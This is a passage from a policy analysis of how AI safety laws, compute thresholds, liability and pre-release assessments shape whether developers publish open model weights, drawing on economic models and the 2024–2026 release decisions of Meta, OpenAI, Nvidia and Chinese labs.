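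If the subscription company expected to pay more than 1.5% of the harm in liability, instead of 1%, it would keep the dangerous model hosted even under a control test with no assessment. But a developer with few assets, or one beyond the reach of American courts, might expect to pay nothing.

The reward for publishing can also be beneficial. Suppose publishing the harmless model would bring other people $50 million in benefits. With no safety duties, the company would still host the model instead of publishing it, because it gains nothing from those benefits. The control test leads it to publish, which is the better choice. Commey argues more generally that a laboratory may publish too little to protect its subscription revenue, or too much because it gains from wide adoption while other people suffer the misuse.

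### Why a developer might stay just below a compute threshold

None of these costs apply to a model below the law's compute threshold. Under the third rule, the chip company would save $6 million by training its harmless model with slightly less than 10^26 operations, because it could then publish without the continuing duties or the assessment. Doing the same with the dangerous model would gain the company $15 million, because it could publish and expect $101 million instead of having to host the model and making $86 million.

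A strict assessment therefore gives a developer the most reason to stay below the threshold when its model is most likely to fail it. The developer might lose little by staying below, because it could make up for some of the missing compute with better data or by distilling a larger model, and leave further training to the people who download the weights.

Constantin (2026) observes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the AI Act's open-source exemption stops where frontier models start. A developer that planned to publish its weights anyway would therefore have a second reason to stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

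It is hard to tell whether any developer has done this, because many do not disclose how much compute they used. Lawmakers could reduce the temptation by defining covered models by their capabilities, as Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would.

### What economic models add

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest formal model of a reward for openness. In it, a developer chooses how open to make its AI model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second company adapts the AI model for a particular use. The law sets a minimum level of openness and fines developers that fall below it. A more open AI model is cheaper to adapt but earns its developer less from licences and subscriptions.

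The authors find a tipping point at which the developer opens its model enough to avoid the fine. In words, the fine at that point is:

*required openness × (lost revenue + cost of preparing the release − gain in reputation − saving on hosting)*

Duties that apply only to hosted models work much like this fine. In the example above, the duties cost the subscription company an extra $8 million if it hosts the model, while publishing the weights would lose it $5 million in business, so it publishes. If the fine is below the tipping point, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. If the fine and the required level of openness are both too high, the developer withdraws the model from the market.

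Qiu and colleagues also find that developers of better models are generally more likely to keep them closed, because those models earn more from subscriptions. This suggests that a control test would mostly affect models somewhat behind the leaders, while the most profitable companies would pay to comply and keep hosting their own models. Their analysis leaves out safety risks and largely treats more openness as good, so it can help predict when a developer will publish weights but can't establish whether it should.

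Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask whether the law should regulate the original developer, the company that adapts its model, or both. They assume that the developer first makes the model safe to some level, and that the adapting company can then make it safer. They also assume that safer models earn more, that the two companies share the revenue, and that each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

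In a simple example based on their formulas, each unit of safety earns $1, the companies split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each company adds 0.25 units, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of about $0.19. If the law requires the second company to bring the total to 0.4, the original developer can add nothing and still collect half the revenue, because the second company must then add the full 0.4 itself. The developer's profit rises to $0.20, the second company's falls to $0.04, and the product's total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

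Minimum standards for both companies can avoid this. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the second company must bring the total to 1, safety doubles and each company earns $0.25. Both are better off because each can rely on the other to meet its standard.

This result counts against proposals like Howard's to regulate only the deployment of AI systems. It also suggests that a control test is risky if the law puts all the remaining duties on hosts and modifiers. But the model fits open weights imperfectly. It assumes that the second company can only add safety, whereas modifiers of open-weight models can remove it. It also assumes that the developer receives part of the second company's revenue, and a developer that publishes under the Apache licence receives none. Under the formulas, such a developer would spend nothing on safety even without a law. A weak rule could not reduce that spending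 further, and a direct duty on the developer would matter even more.

Commey models the harm that these calculations take as given. Keeping a model hosted protects people only as far as it delays attackers, some of whom can steal the weights or use a similar model from another country. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders, such as small security teams, need about 1.43 years. After a year of restriction, 61% of those attackers would have a substitute, but only 50% of the defenders would. Publishing at the start would therefore increase the defenders' access more than the attackers'.

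Commey's argument shows that the $200 million in the worked example should count only the harm that publishing adds. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, that figure could be much lower. Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish. Casual criminals with no other source would gain almost the full benefit of a release, and nobody could undo it. His rates are also illustrative rather than measured.

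Developers can rely too freely on the argument that their own model adds little risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can raise risk substantially even if each adds an acceptable amount. If ten developers, one after another, each raised the existing risk by 5%, the total would end up 63% higher than at the start, even though each could truthfully say that its own model had changed little.

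### Release decisions from 2024 to 2026

Past releases of model weights cannot directly show how control tests affect decisions to publish. SB 1047 never became law, and the state laws that followed do not limit reporting duties based on developer control or require a shutdown capability. The release record can still show what reasons developers gave and whether their decisions followed changes in the law.

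Meta has changed direction most often. When it published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. A year later he wrote that more powerful systems would bring safety risks, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights, and by July it was selling access to a newer version.

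Meta then partly reversed course. In August Zuckerberg published a manifesto in favour of open-source AI, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). In early September the company would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. On 15 October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as an 816-billion-parameter model for coding and other agent work. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in its internal risk framework, according to Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026). Meta kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security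 and performance, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

California's SB 53 was in force throughout 2026 and counts both publishing weights and offering a hosted service as deployment, so it cannot explain why Meta closed one model in April and opened another in October. The federal bills introduced in July might have influenced the company, but so might competition from Kimi K3 and the chance to sell access to its best model. Meta's stated concern about security is plausible, but it would also be a convenient reason to protect a new source of revenue.

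In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming image-reading Llama models in the EU, saying that European rules were too unpredictable. This is better evidence of deterrence than predictions about SB 1047, because Meta withheld the models. But its dispute with European regulators was mainly about training on people's personal data and had little to do with liability for modified copies.

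In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache licence that August, while keeping its leading models closed. Competition therefore seems to have been one reason for the release.

Safety tests also gave OpenAI some support. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that rival open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. These results suggest that gpt-oss added little to what was already public, but also that open-weight models had nearly caught up with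 closed ones in a dangerous field.

Nvidia and Amazon can profit from open weights without selling a model. In June 2024 Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B was the largest openly available model, according to Howard. Nvidia offered it for generating training data, which helps other companies train models, usually on Nvidia's chips. Amazon has also published weights, and it rents servers to customers who run other companies' open models. As Commey notes, a cloud provider can make money whether models are open or closed. Such companies would probably publish under a control test, but they already have strong reasons to publish without one.

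Chinese developers have other reasons to publish weights. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) suggests that doing so helps Chinese companies compete despite trade restrictions. It also fits their government's 2025 plan for global AI governance, which called for cross-border open-source communities. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges companies to run them on its cloud service. American safety law is unlikely to be the main influence on these developers' decisions to publish.

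China's rules have an effect similar to that of a control test. Commey explains that they put duties on companies that offer AI services to the public in China, including security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. The rules give the authorities no power to recall copies abroad. A company can therefore publish weights for the rest of the world without monitoring foreign users. But publishing does not free most leading Chinese developers from these duties, because they also run services in China.

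Even without any safety law, a company's best level of openness can change over time. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that expects a competitor to arrive later. Openness attracts customers now but also makes it easier for them to adapt the competitor's model. If customers learn little that ties them to the first model, the developer opens it fully, charges a high fee and accepts that they will leave. If they learn somewhat more, it restricts openness to keep them. If they learn a great deal, it can be more open again and lower its fee. A company could therefore reverse its policy twice for commercial reasons alone. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) describes a simpler trade-off between earning licence fees now and speeding up innovation that could benefit the developer later, and finds that Zuckerberg's remarks about Llama fit it.

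Researchers would normally separate a law's effect from that of commercial motives by comparing places with and without the law. This works badly for published weights because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, a developer cannot open a model in one state and keep it closed in another. Comparing similar models just above and just below a compute threshold would work better, but it would require training compute figures, which developers often keep secret.

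### Assessment before release

A strict assessment before release most directly addresses the incentive to publish weights, because it applies while the developer still controls every copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers tie each release to concrete, testable criteria and withhold the weights if they cannot release them safely. MacCarthy would require reviews of both open and closed models and ban any model that failed. He accepts that offshore copies would be hard to reach, but argues that a ban could still bind the American download sites and cloud companies that most people rely on.

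The main danger of a strict assessment is that it could block harmless models. In the worked example, where the assessment for hosting costs $2 million, the subscription company would publish its harmless model only if the assessment for publishing cost less than $5 million. An open-weight assessment will usually cost more than one for hosting because it has to cover tampering. Regulators could keep the cost down by paying for shared tests or by exempting models that are clearly weaker than those already public. If they exempted weaker models, they would need to compare each one with a fixed baseline, or a series of small increases in capability could pass unnoticed.

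Some assessments would recommend a delay so that trusted defenders could use the model first. The delay helps them only if they finish their protections before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Suppose defenders need six months on average and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate. With a delay of eleven days, the gap between K3's launch and the release of its weights, defenders would finish before both events only about 6% of the time, compared with about 64% for a delay of a year. A short delay may still be useful for finding faults in the model.

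### Safe harbours and narrower control tests

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) would explicitly reward laboratories for publishing weights by giving them a safe harbour from antitrust law. The leading American laboratories want this legal protection so that they can cooperate against threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. To qualify, a laboratory would have to promise to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The paper argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

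This approach has an advantage over a control test, which lets a laboratory escape its duties by publishing weights. Here, the laboratory is rewarded for publishing models that have passed an evaluation. The approach could also benefit the public in ways that a company selling subscriptions has no reason to consider. But the protection would have to be worth more than the revenue the laboratory gave up, and a company that saw little value in cooperating with its competitors could decline. The schedule might also pressure evaluators to approve a model on time. The evaluation would need to cover tampered copies, and a laboratory whose model failed should be able to miss a release date without losing its protection.

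The proposal would not protect developers from liability for what other people do with their models, but a different safe harbour could do so for developers that had passed a strict assessment. Ball credits broad liability waivers with much of the success of open-source software, and a conditional waiver would meet Askonas's objection to indefinite liability. The waiver should not cover developers that hid test results or ignored dangers they knew about. Even then, victims would get no compensation from the developer if a disaster followed a careful but mistaken assessment. Lawmakers could require developers of the most capable models to carry insurance in exchange for the waiver.

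Lawmakers could also narrow the control test, applying it to the duty to shut models down but not to the duties to test them before release and report incidents the developer already knows about. They could require a developer that publishes weights to use some of the money it saves on monitoring for work it can still do, such as testing popular modified versions and warning hosts about dangerous ones. In the worked example, requiring the subscription company to spend $4 million a year on this work would be enough to make it host its dangerous model again, though it would host the harmless one too.
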